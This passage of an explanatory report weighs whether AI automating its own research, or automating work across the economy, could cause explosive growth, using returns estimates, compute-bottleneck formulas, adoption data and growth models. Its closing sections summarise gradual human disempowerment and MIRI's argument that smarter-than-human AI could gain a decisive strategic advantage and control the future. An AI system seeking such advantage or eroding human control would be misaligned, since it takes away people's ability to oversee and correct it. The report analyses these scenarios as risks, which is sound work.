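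Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates may be too high for a loop on fixed hardware, because they cover years when computing power grew rapidly, and some software improvements work only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers have a lot of computing power for training than when they have little. Similar discoveries might be worth less if computing power stopped growing. The estimates could also be too low, because most omit improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better use of tools.

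Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly software progress would speed up if the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. The calculation uses an average λ of 1.4, which would mean that doubling research effort more than doubles the rate of discovery. Most economic models cap λ at 1. With that cap and the same r, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months, so the higher λ does not change the result much.

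Runaway growth depends more on how quickly each round of improvement can be completed. The ninth doubling would have to take about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could partly get around this by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to train faster. But the equations produce infinite growth in a finite time only if each round keeps getting shorter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord pays special attention to the length of each round, or "generation time", and concludes that such runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

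### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that ideas for better training methods are worth little until tested, and testing them takes computing power. If a million AI researchers replaced a thousand people without any new chips, each would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments that each person had. Epoch AI argues that if thought and experiments are poor substitutes for each other in research, the acceleration lasts only until computing power runs short.

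Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, X is research labour, Z is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 when ρ is negative.

Epoch knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used one from elsewhere in the economy. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. If today's amounts of X and Z are both set to 1 and given equal weights, Y is also 1. Increasing labour tenfold then raises output only 2.4 times, and increasing it a hundredfold raises output 3.7 times. As X grows without limit, X^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or about 5. Unlimited research labour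 would therefore make research only about five times as productive.

The limit changes enormously with small changes in the elasticity.

| Elasticity | ρ | Greatest rise in output from unlimited labour, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the objection with a ρ of −0.2, which gives a maximum speed-up of about 30 times. Even a fivefold speed-up would be a large change, since the first five years of research would take one year. But the jump would happen only once. After research effort reached its ceiling, progress would slow again because each new improvement would still be harder to find than the last.

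Computing power can also prevent an explosion without putting a ceiling on output. If the elasticity is exactly 1, output can grow without limit, but only the part of research that depends on labour feeds back into the loop. A summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's article puts computing power's share at about two thirds. That cuts the effective returns to roughly a third of their value, which takes them below 1, too low for an explosion. Even the highest central value in the table of estimates, 1.89, would fall to about 0.6.

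### Does a figure from manufacturing apply?

There is little reason to expect AI research to have the same elasticity as manufacturing. A factory that doubles its workers without adding machines soon has idle workers. In research, more thought can reduce the number of experiments needed for a result. Researchers can catch a mistake before an expensive run, choose the most promising of twenty ideas, or test an idea on a small model to predict how it will work on a large one. Forms of AI progress that need few experiments would also become more attractive if thought were abundant and computing power scarce.

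The equal weights are another assumption. If the formula started from a laboratory with all of today's computers and one slow researcher, equal weights would imply that adding any number of brilliant colleagues could make the laboratory at most five times as productive, which is absurd. Labour is so scarce there that it should get nearly all the weight. With an elasticity of 0.7, putting four fifths of the weight on labour raises the limit from 5 times to about 43, while putting one third on it lowers the limit to 2.6.

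Economists can estimate the weights from spending if they assume that companies buy the mix of people and computers that gives them the most for their money. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. The present mix may therefore be less favourable to an explosion than the equal weights suggest.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. On a simple reading, they were replacing labour with computing power, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

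But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at that scale instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative, and the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms do not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the final training run by the same proportion.

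The data don't show which of the two readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which seriously weakens the estimate that favours Epoch's objection. The objection may still be right, but the figure of five only illustrates it.

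A company could learn much more by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### How much AI research AI does now

By Anthropic's figures, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only part of research, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. In September, Anthropic published a broader index. Its staff divided the work of developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of this work that Claude "leads", doing it autonomously with only high-level human supervision, rose from under 1% in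 February 2026 to 26% in August.

Such a fast rise would be important if the ratings are right, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the total shares, without the individual tasks or their ratings. The weights also measure how long people spent on a task, which may differ from how much the task contributes to progress.

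Anthropic has also reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work because, by Amdahl's law, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast even if that 26% took no time. AI assistance with the rest adds to that speedup, but full automation alone would double the speed only if AI did half the work instantly.

OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. GPT-6 also fails some debugging tasks from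 OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. But the results suggest that an index of completed tasks could fail to measure the judgment needed to turn competent work into a sound finding.

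Some evidence suggests that this judgment is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Choosing a project is harder to score than choosing the next step in one that people have started, so this comparison also leaves the hardest part of research largely unmeasured.

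### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next, because the share of work that AI does is not enough to determine whether progress will sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

In their data, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assume that r is 1, so the next doubling of efficiency requires research effort to double. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

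The estimated actual gain is 9% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which gives the 9% figure when spread over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

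The staff's estimate is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and researchers' productivity is only one part of research effort, which also includes computing power. Both points suggest that the loop was weaker than 9% over this period. But 9% is an average across the whole period, and newer models seem to add more for each point than older ones. The average could be below the threshold while the latest models are close to it. Chan and colleagues also say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite this same research, so their statement is not a second measurement.

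Tadepalli's calculation, published in late October, gives less reason to doubt an explosion. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from a unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, but AI does not have to take over every task.

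To estimate capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. In his data, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. When he allowed for uncertainty in each input, both were above 1 in 49% of his simulations.

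He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate assumes that a task's length indicates how hard it is for AI, which is doubtful for open-ended questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set. His model also covers only the computing power needed to run AI researchers, not the power needed for training and experiments. The constraint Epoch describes could therefore prevent an explosion even in the simulations where both conditions hold.

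Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. The most useful result is that knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. By this account, the rising share of research that Claude leads is less informative than figures on how much computing power new models need to do the same work, but companies mostly don't publish those figures.

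The size of any explosion is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden think it would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and they give about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Progress could also accelerate without meeting the strict test. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce better models. This economic loop is slower because it depends on construction and investment, but because of it, there is less reassurance in finding that the software loop falls slightly short of the threshold.

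### From better AI research to other capabilities

An accelerating software loop would bring other capabilities sooner only if its improvements carried over to them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI systems could keep getting better at making AI software efficient without improving much at, say, running a hospital.

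This is plausible because the loop works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. An AI agent can try a change to a training program, measure the result and learn from it within hours. In biology, it may need noisy data from the physical world that is slow to collect. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect software, mathematics and some computational chemistry to speed up before messier fields.

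Even progress in algorithms could come in spurts. If a program uses only half of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed by using the rest. If training a model requires two processes and AI speeds up only one, the other will soon take up most of the computing power. The loop of AI improving AI would then stall until AI could speed up the other process too.

However, a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. The claim that AI research speeds up progress in every other capability depends largely on such discoveries. Without them, automating AI research would still give useful early warning of advances in cyberattack, where software can test its own results, but much weaker warning of changes in medicine or manufacturing.

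## Automating work across the whole economy

In Epoch AI's 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary paid work, such as that of shop assistants, estate agents and IT staff. Formal research is a small part of the economy, and they reported that Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They were answering the view, common among leaders of AI companies, that AI will matter most for research. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, had said that AI's effect on scientific progress was likely to "surpass everything else".

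Erdil and Barnett agree that AI that could only do research would be very valuable, and think it would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they dispute that research would be the most valuable use of such a system.

### Where American growth has come from

The evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its sources. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of this came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more or better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain.

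The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 of those 0.8 points to research paid for by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add about 0.2 points for public research, based on a 2023 study by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | About 0.95 | 50% |
| Private research | 0.2 | 11% |
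| Public research | 0.2 | 11% |
| Other productivity gains, such as better management, learning by doing and the spread of knowledge | 0.4 | 21% |
| Remainder, such as changes in workers' education and experience | About 0.15 | 8% |

Growth of 1.9% a year raises output per hour by about 90% over 34 years. Without the 0.4 percentage points from research, the rise is about 66%.

This subtraction probably understates research's contribution, since firms buy new equipment partly because research has improved it. In the standard model of economic growth, equipment per worker eventually stops rising unless technology improves, so some of the growth from capital deepening should be credited to research. With a labour share of 0.6, each point of productivity growth eventually produces about 1.7 points of growth in output per hour. Research would then explain about 0.67 of the 1.9 points, or 35%.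 If research accounted for all productivity growth, as some economists assume, its share would be 70%.

Spillovers could also raise the true figure, because a firm's discovery often benefits its competitors and customers more than the firm itself, and statisticians may miss some of those benefits. Erdil and Barnett think it would still be hard to argue that research explains most productivity growth, because productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons. They may be right, but the share of growth due to research could plausibly be from a fifth to well over half, depending on how economists treat investment and spillovers.

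### How much a given amount of AI labour would add

The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. For labour in the United States, it is about 0.6. Erdil and Barnett estimate that it is about 0.12 for research, a fifth as much. Even a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which assumes that research drives all productivity growth, implies an elasticity of only about 0.3 for research.

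Doubling all labour would therefore raise output by about 52%, while doubling research would raise it by 9% to 23%. But doubling all labour takes about 20 times as many AI workers as doubling research labour, so a fairer comparison is how much the same amount of AI labour would add in each use.

| AI labour, compared with all human labour today | All of it in research, elasticity 0.12 | All of it in research, elasticity 0.3 | Spread across the economy |
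|---|---|---|---|
| 1% as much | 2% more output | 6% more output | 0.6% more output |
| The same amount | 1.4 times the output | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 50 times as much | 2.3 times | 7.9 times | 10.6 times |

These figures are only illustrative. They assume that equipment stays fixed, that the whole effect of research spending comes from researchers, and that the elasticities stay the same however much labour changes. Research also takes longer to produce benefits. Still, the figures suggest that AI labour is better used for research while it is scarce and for ordinary work once it is abundant. The conclusion that broad automation matters more is therefore most plausible for a later period, when companies can run huge numbers of AI workers cheaply.

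A firm that uses AI to answer customers' calls keeps most of the savings, but if it uses AI for research, competitors may copy the results. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect most AI systems to earn their revenue outside research, even where research would do more good for society.

Past data are also a weak guide to a world with abundant research labour, because human research effort grew by only a few per cent a year in the decades they cover. Nobody has observed a thousandfold increase. The extra researchers might mostly duplicate one another's work, or they might find whole new industries. If AI research became self-accelerating, its past share of growth would be little help in predicting future growth. Erdil and Barnett think such acceleration is unlikely, mainly because they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop it.

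Broad automation has its own feedback loop. Today, doubling an economy's machines does not double its output, because the number of workers stays the same. If AI and robots could do the work, a growing economy could spend part of its output on more of both, and doubling all the inputs would double the output. Workers and managers also learn as they produce more, so output might rise even faster than the inputs. Erdil and Barnett therefore think growth could eventually reach ten times today's rate or more without formal research causing most of the acceleration.

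### Whether research is among the last jobs to go

Erdil and Barnett also argue that by the time AI can do everything researchers do, it will be able to do most other jobs too. If research needed only reasoning, AI could automate it well before ordinary work. But researchers, they say, also handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and manage projects lasting months or years.

They illustrate the point with medical scientists, using 14 job tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations. They judge that only six of the tasks need abstract reasoning alone, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug dosages and procedures is in this group. The other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

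The labels support the modest claim that a reasoning-only system cannot replace a medical scientist, but they are weak evidence for anything stronger. Erdil and Barnett describe their labels as guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they label advising doctors as purely abstract reasoning but planning and directing studies as more than that, although both require judgment and dealing with people. Counting tasks also doesn't measure how much time each takes or how much it contributes to discoveries. And medical science involves much more laboratory work than mathematics or AI research.

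In one analysis, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sorted the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or a person to be physically present. Much of the work fell into the last two groups, but one model's labels are hard to trust without a comparison with the judgments of people who do the jobs. Computer use is also less of an obstacle to automation than it was in 2025, because AI agents now run long projects on computers by themselves. The need for physical presence is likely to remain an obstacle for longer.

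AI research may therefore be an exception to the order that Erdil and Barnett expect. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even if each AI worker is expensive to run. The field is also lightly regulated and, unlike surgery or electrical work, it tolerates failed attempts, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Anthropic puts the share of its research and development that Claude leads at 26%. If that is roughly right, it suggests that AI research is ahead of most of the economy in automation. Laboratory biology seems closer to the order Erdil and Barnett expect.

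They also predict that if AI takes over ordinary jobs first, people will have lived through several disruptive waves of automation, and public opinion will have changed, before AI brings explosive growth or much longer lives. If AI research is automated first, far fewer people will have had such a warning.

### Weak links

The elasticity of 0.6 implies that more labour keeps raising output without limit. That is doubtful if AI can do some jobs and not others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the scarcest ones limit the total. They call these tasks weak links. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Benjamin Jones, who modelled research laboratories.)

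In the model, a firm uses either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3, so plenty of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and that nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that AI does with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
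|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour, or a third of GDP, as a stand-in for cognitive work | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would make the economy about 1% richer, and perfect automation of all cognitive work would make it about 20% richer. These estimates are low because the calculation holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. If programmers and accountants retrained as nurses and electricians, that output would increase and GDP would rise further.

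History gives some support to the idea that automating many tasks matters more than excelling at a few. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the number of transistors in a typical pocket has risen by a factor of more than 100 million since the early 1970s, yet income from computing has stayed at only a few per cent of the American economy because prices fell so fast. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The gains came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

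The estimate depends on knowing which tasks firms automated and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list a sector's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement", and in their January draft they warned that it was the weak point in their results. In the private business sector, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

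In their March 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti then project the model forward under two scenarios. In both, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy produces more ideas.

If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, economic growth would rise from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be 13% higher than under constant growth. For about 75 years, the results would hardly differ whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do 3% of them.

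If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result shows only that the model leaves out limits on growth, such as a shortage of energy. The projections are still changing, and Jones's slides from May include a growth rate of 13% in the faster scenario.

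The scenarios differ so much because of a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. When Φ is below 1 and people always do at least a shrinking sliver of the work, growth per person settles at a rate of:

Φn/(1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, set at 1% a year. Private business has a Φ of 0.95, which gives a long-run growth rate of 19%, though the economy takes a very long time to approach it. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9%. Any value above 1 makes growth explode, and the computer industry's Φ is 2.06. Because 0.95 is close to 1 and rests on rough estimates of past automation, the model is much better evidence for a slow initial acceleration than for any particular long-run outcome.

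These results don't clearly support either side of the argument over research. They favour broad automation, because growth takes off only when machines have taken over nearly all tasks. But ideas improve the machines, and the model uses the same set of tasks to produce both goods and ideas, so it cannot show whether automating research matters more than automating the production of goods.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the model, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It accepts that weak links exist but argues that humans will soon no longer be among them. If robots can do general physical labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, the remaining limits will be things such as energy. On this view, it will no longer matter much that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because machines will do the scarce tasks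 too.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to beat human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. That forecast relies partly on extending METR's time horizons for AI systems from cognitive to physical work. This is a leap, because a robot needs reliable hardware as well as a capable model, and its mistakes can injure people. The disagreement is a reason to watch how quickly general-purpose robots improve outside the laboratory, which will probably be a better guide to economic growth than another year of better test scores in mathematics.

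### Adoption

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper, but real firms take longer. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that many things limit how quickly a new capability affects the economy. Someone has to build a product around the capability, organisations have to change how they work, and many industries have to satisfy regulators.

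Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, from later adaptation, such as extreme personalisation. A model can improve greatly in a month, but a hospital may need years to change its staffing, renegotiate its insurance and decide who is responsible when an AI system misreads a scan.

Recent figures mostly fit this account. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported that the share saying yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, the share would take almost five more years to reach half, though it may get there sooner because new technologies often spread faster once they are established. However, the survey counts a firm that drafts an occasional email with AI the same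 as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of surveyed companies reporting any effect on operating profit had not risen.

Software is a harder test for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because programmers adopted AI early and face little regulation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Downloads showed no corresponding increase. By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would speed up releases 1.3-fold if coding made up about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. In that case, even a much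 better coding model would raise releases to at most about 56% above their level before AI, until AI also took over some of the other work.

Some of the extra code may be worth less, too. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. Development sped up a great deal at first, but the gain faded. The code also became more complex and produced more warnings in automatic checks. These problems lasted and contributed to the slowdown. Newer models may write cleaner code, so the size of the effect is probably out of date.

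None of these studies proves that slow adoption, rather than limited capability, is holding back AI's economic effects. A company may see no effect on profit because its managers have failed to reorganise the work, or because its AI agents make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. Surveys of AI use cannot easily distinguish these causes. A better test would compare established firms with new ones built around AI. If the new firms grew far faster with the same models, organisational habits would be the main obstacle.

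Some capabilities might also remove the limits on how fast firms adopt AI. If an AI system could join a company's video calls, read its files and learn a job as a new employee does, the company would have to reorganise much less than it would for a tool that staff must learn to use. Claude's role at Anthropic suggests that adoption is already quick when a company uses AI it developed itself. Slow adoption of today's products is therefore only partial evidence of how fast firms would adopt a much more complete substitute for a worker.

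*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", because a transformation that takes 40 years can still have unprecedented results. Charles Jones projects slow effects, yet he believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

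### Value and stakes

Economic output is also an incomplete measure of how much a capability matters. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than the revenue from selling it, and it might add very little to measured GDP once the patents had expired. A country that automated the design of weapons could gain much more power over its neighbours while its economy barely grew. These examples don't refute Erdil and Barnett's argument, which is about growth and economic value, but they limit what it implies about which capabilities matter most.

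Slow adoption offers less protection against harm than against job losses because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Jones observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because damaging a single link can be enough to break the chain. For example, someone might use an AI that is brilliant only at software to hack the financial system, even though that AI could do little for economic growth.

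*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that broad automation of human work could take away most of humanity's influence over its future, even if no AI system rebels and capabilities never advance suddenly.

Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, so workers can bargain or strike. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers who lose the cooperation of all three rarely last. Culture spreads through people, so beliefs and practices that ruin everyone who holds them tend to die out. Laws and elections also protect people, but they too depend on human labour to keep working.

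If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each of these ties weakens. A government funded by automated companies has less reason to invest in its citizens' education or listen to their complaints. Some states that rely on oil revenue show a mild version of this problem, because their rulers can pay for the army and the police without taxing the public much. With automated security forces, rulers would not need the loyalty of the police either.

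Automation could erode people's economic and political power without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that slows automation may fall behind its rivals. Economic and political losses then reinforce one another. Companies with few human workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws make it easier to replace more people. By the time most people noticed, they might have too little power left to reverse the change.

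This argument gives a reason to watch broad automation even when growth is modest. Most people would lose their bargaining power only if AI did most kinds of work, and automating AI research would directly replace few people.

It also depends on whether any scarce human tasks remain. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do 3% of tasks, labour's share of income eventually rises towards 100%, because machines make everything else so cheap. All income goes to the owners of capital only if machines take over every task. The economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore requires nearly complete automation. The political argument may require less, since a ruler with automated police could ignore the public even if human workers such as nurses were very well paid.

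People could have income without working, by owning shares in automated companies or receiving payments from the state, as pensioners do now. Jones notes that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount of income to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. This is a strong reply to the fear that most people would become poor for lack of resources, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that people would keep the power to insist on their share. Pensioners have that power partly because they vote and because their governments still depend on the cooperation of other citizens.

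Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the scenario was plausible if each AI system reliably did what its operator intended at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems how to protect their interests, and the systems would warn them well before they lost control. Such advice is probably enough if the problem is ignorance. But if each company and country knows the danger and fears losing to a rival that automates faster, better advice is useful only if it helps them reach and enforce an agreement. Reliable systems might help with that too, for example by monitoring compliance, but they would also obey people who wanted to take power for themselves.

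The original *AI as Normal Technology* essay rejects an earlier step in the argument. It predicts that people will remain in control and that more of their work will consist of directing and supervising AI. Much of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear would then remain, as long as human supervision still added something. If AI systems eventually made better decisions without supervision, competition would put pressure on those jobs too, and perhaps only a legal requirement would preserve them.

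## General intelligence beyond the human level

If AI systems made better decisions without human supervision, they would have overtaken people in reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, thinks this ability, which it calls general intelligence, matters more than any other. MIRI uses the term to mean the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. On this view, research and paid work are among the many things a good enough general reasoner could do.

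### MIRI's argument

Two short statements, MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) and *Why AI Safety?*, set out the case. Put together, they argue that:

1. Humans dominate other species mainly because they are better at reasoning, planning and science.
2. These abilities come from a fairly small set of adaptations that separate humans from chimpanzees, and not from a separate mental module for each subject.
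3. Machines can become much better than any human at reasoning, planning and science.
4. Therefore, the decisions of such machines would largely determine the future.

People took up most of what they now do too recently for evolution to have produced a separate mental module for each activity. Their distant ancestors did not do theoretical physics, write software or perform heart surgery. The genus *Homo* split from its relatives only about 2.8 million years ago, a short time for evolution. MIRI infers that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is not extremely complicated, and that engineers might need only a short list of key insights to reproduce it.

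The economist Robin Hanson has defended versions of the opposite view, that people have a collection of special-purpose modules and no general ability. On this view, AI would improve at one task after another and would never suddenly become much more useful by acquiring "generality."

The argument that machines could exceed human intelligence starts from two premises: brains are physical systems, and nothing suggests that evolution has reached the physical limit. A later version of the argument, MIRI's *The Problem*, relies more on hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but a company can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

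MIRI is least certain of its claim that great intelligence would give an AI system control of the future, because this depends on the system being able to gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. MIRI also believes that such systems would not be beneficial by default, but the argument that their effects would be large does not depend on that belief.

Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that smarter-than-human AI would be enormously important, not that less capable systems would matter less. To use it as a criterion for which capabilities matter most, MIRI also needs to show that AI's largest effects can't happen before general intelligence.

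### STEM-level AGI

Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to fill this gap in 2023 by specifying how general a system has to be. His threshold is "STEM-level AGI", a system that has whatever lets human brains do all of the hard sciences, even though those brains didn't evolve to do science. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, falls far short because it can only consider positions on a board, while a scientist has to consider possible states of the physical world.

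Bensinger expects that only a generally intelligent system will automate work such as open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, or all the scientific work that people do in a particular hard science. He accepts that engineers could in principle build a narrow system for either, but thinks they will find a general reasoner first, as evolution did. He also thinks that one system that could do all the sciences would be worth much more than separate systems for each. For example, designing a medical implant involves materials, electronics and immunology, and a single mind that understood all three could avoid a design that works electrically but provokes the immune system.

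Karnofsky's argument for PASTA, his process for automating science, suggests that the largest effects might arrive without any one system reaching Bensinger's threshold, if a collection of narrow systems could together do all the work of research.

So far, the evidence on which comes first favours Bensinger. The AI systems that have come closest to doing a scientist's job are language models trained on almost every subject, such as the OpenAI model that found new proofs and the Claude agents that searched gene databases. AlphaFold is narrow and very useful, but it does only one step of the work. Yet these general-purpose models reached research mathematics well before they could do a mathematician's whole job. A company might combine many copies, each with different tools and extra training, into a system that works like PASTA even if no single copy could do all of a scientist's work. Karnofsky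 could then be right that full generality is unnecessary, and Bensinger could be right that broad models are the easiest way to build such a system.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could be smarter than humans, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

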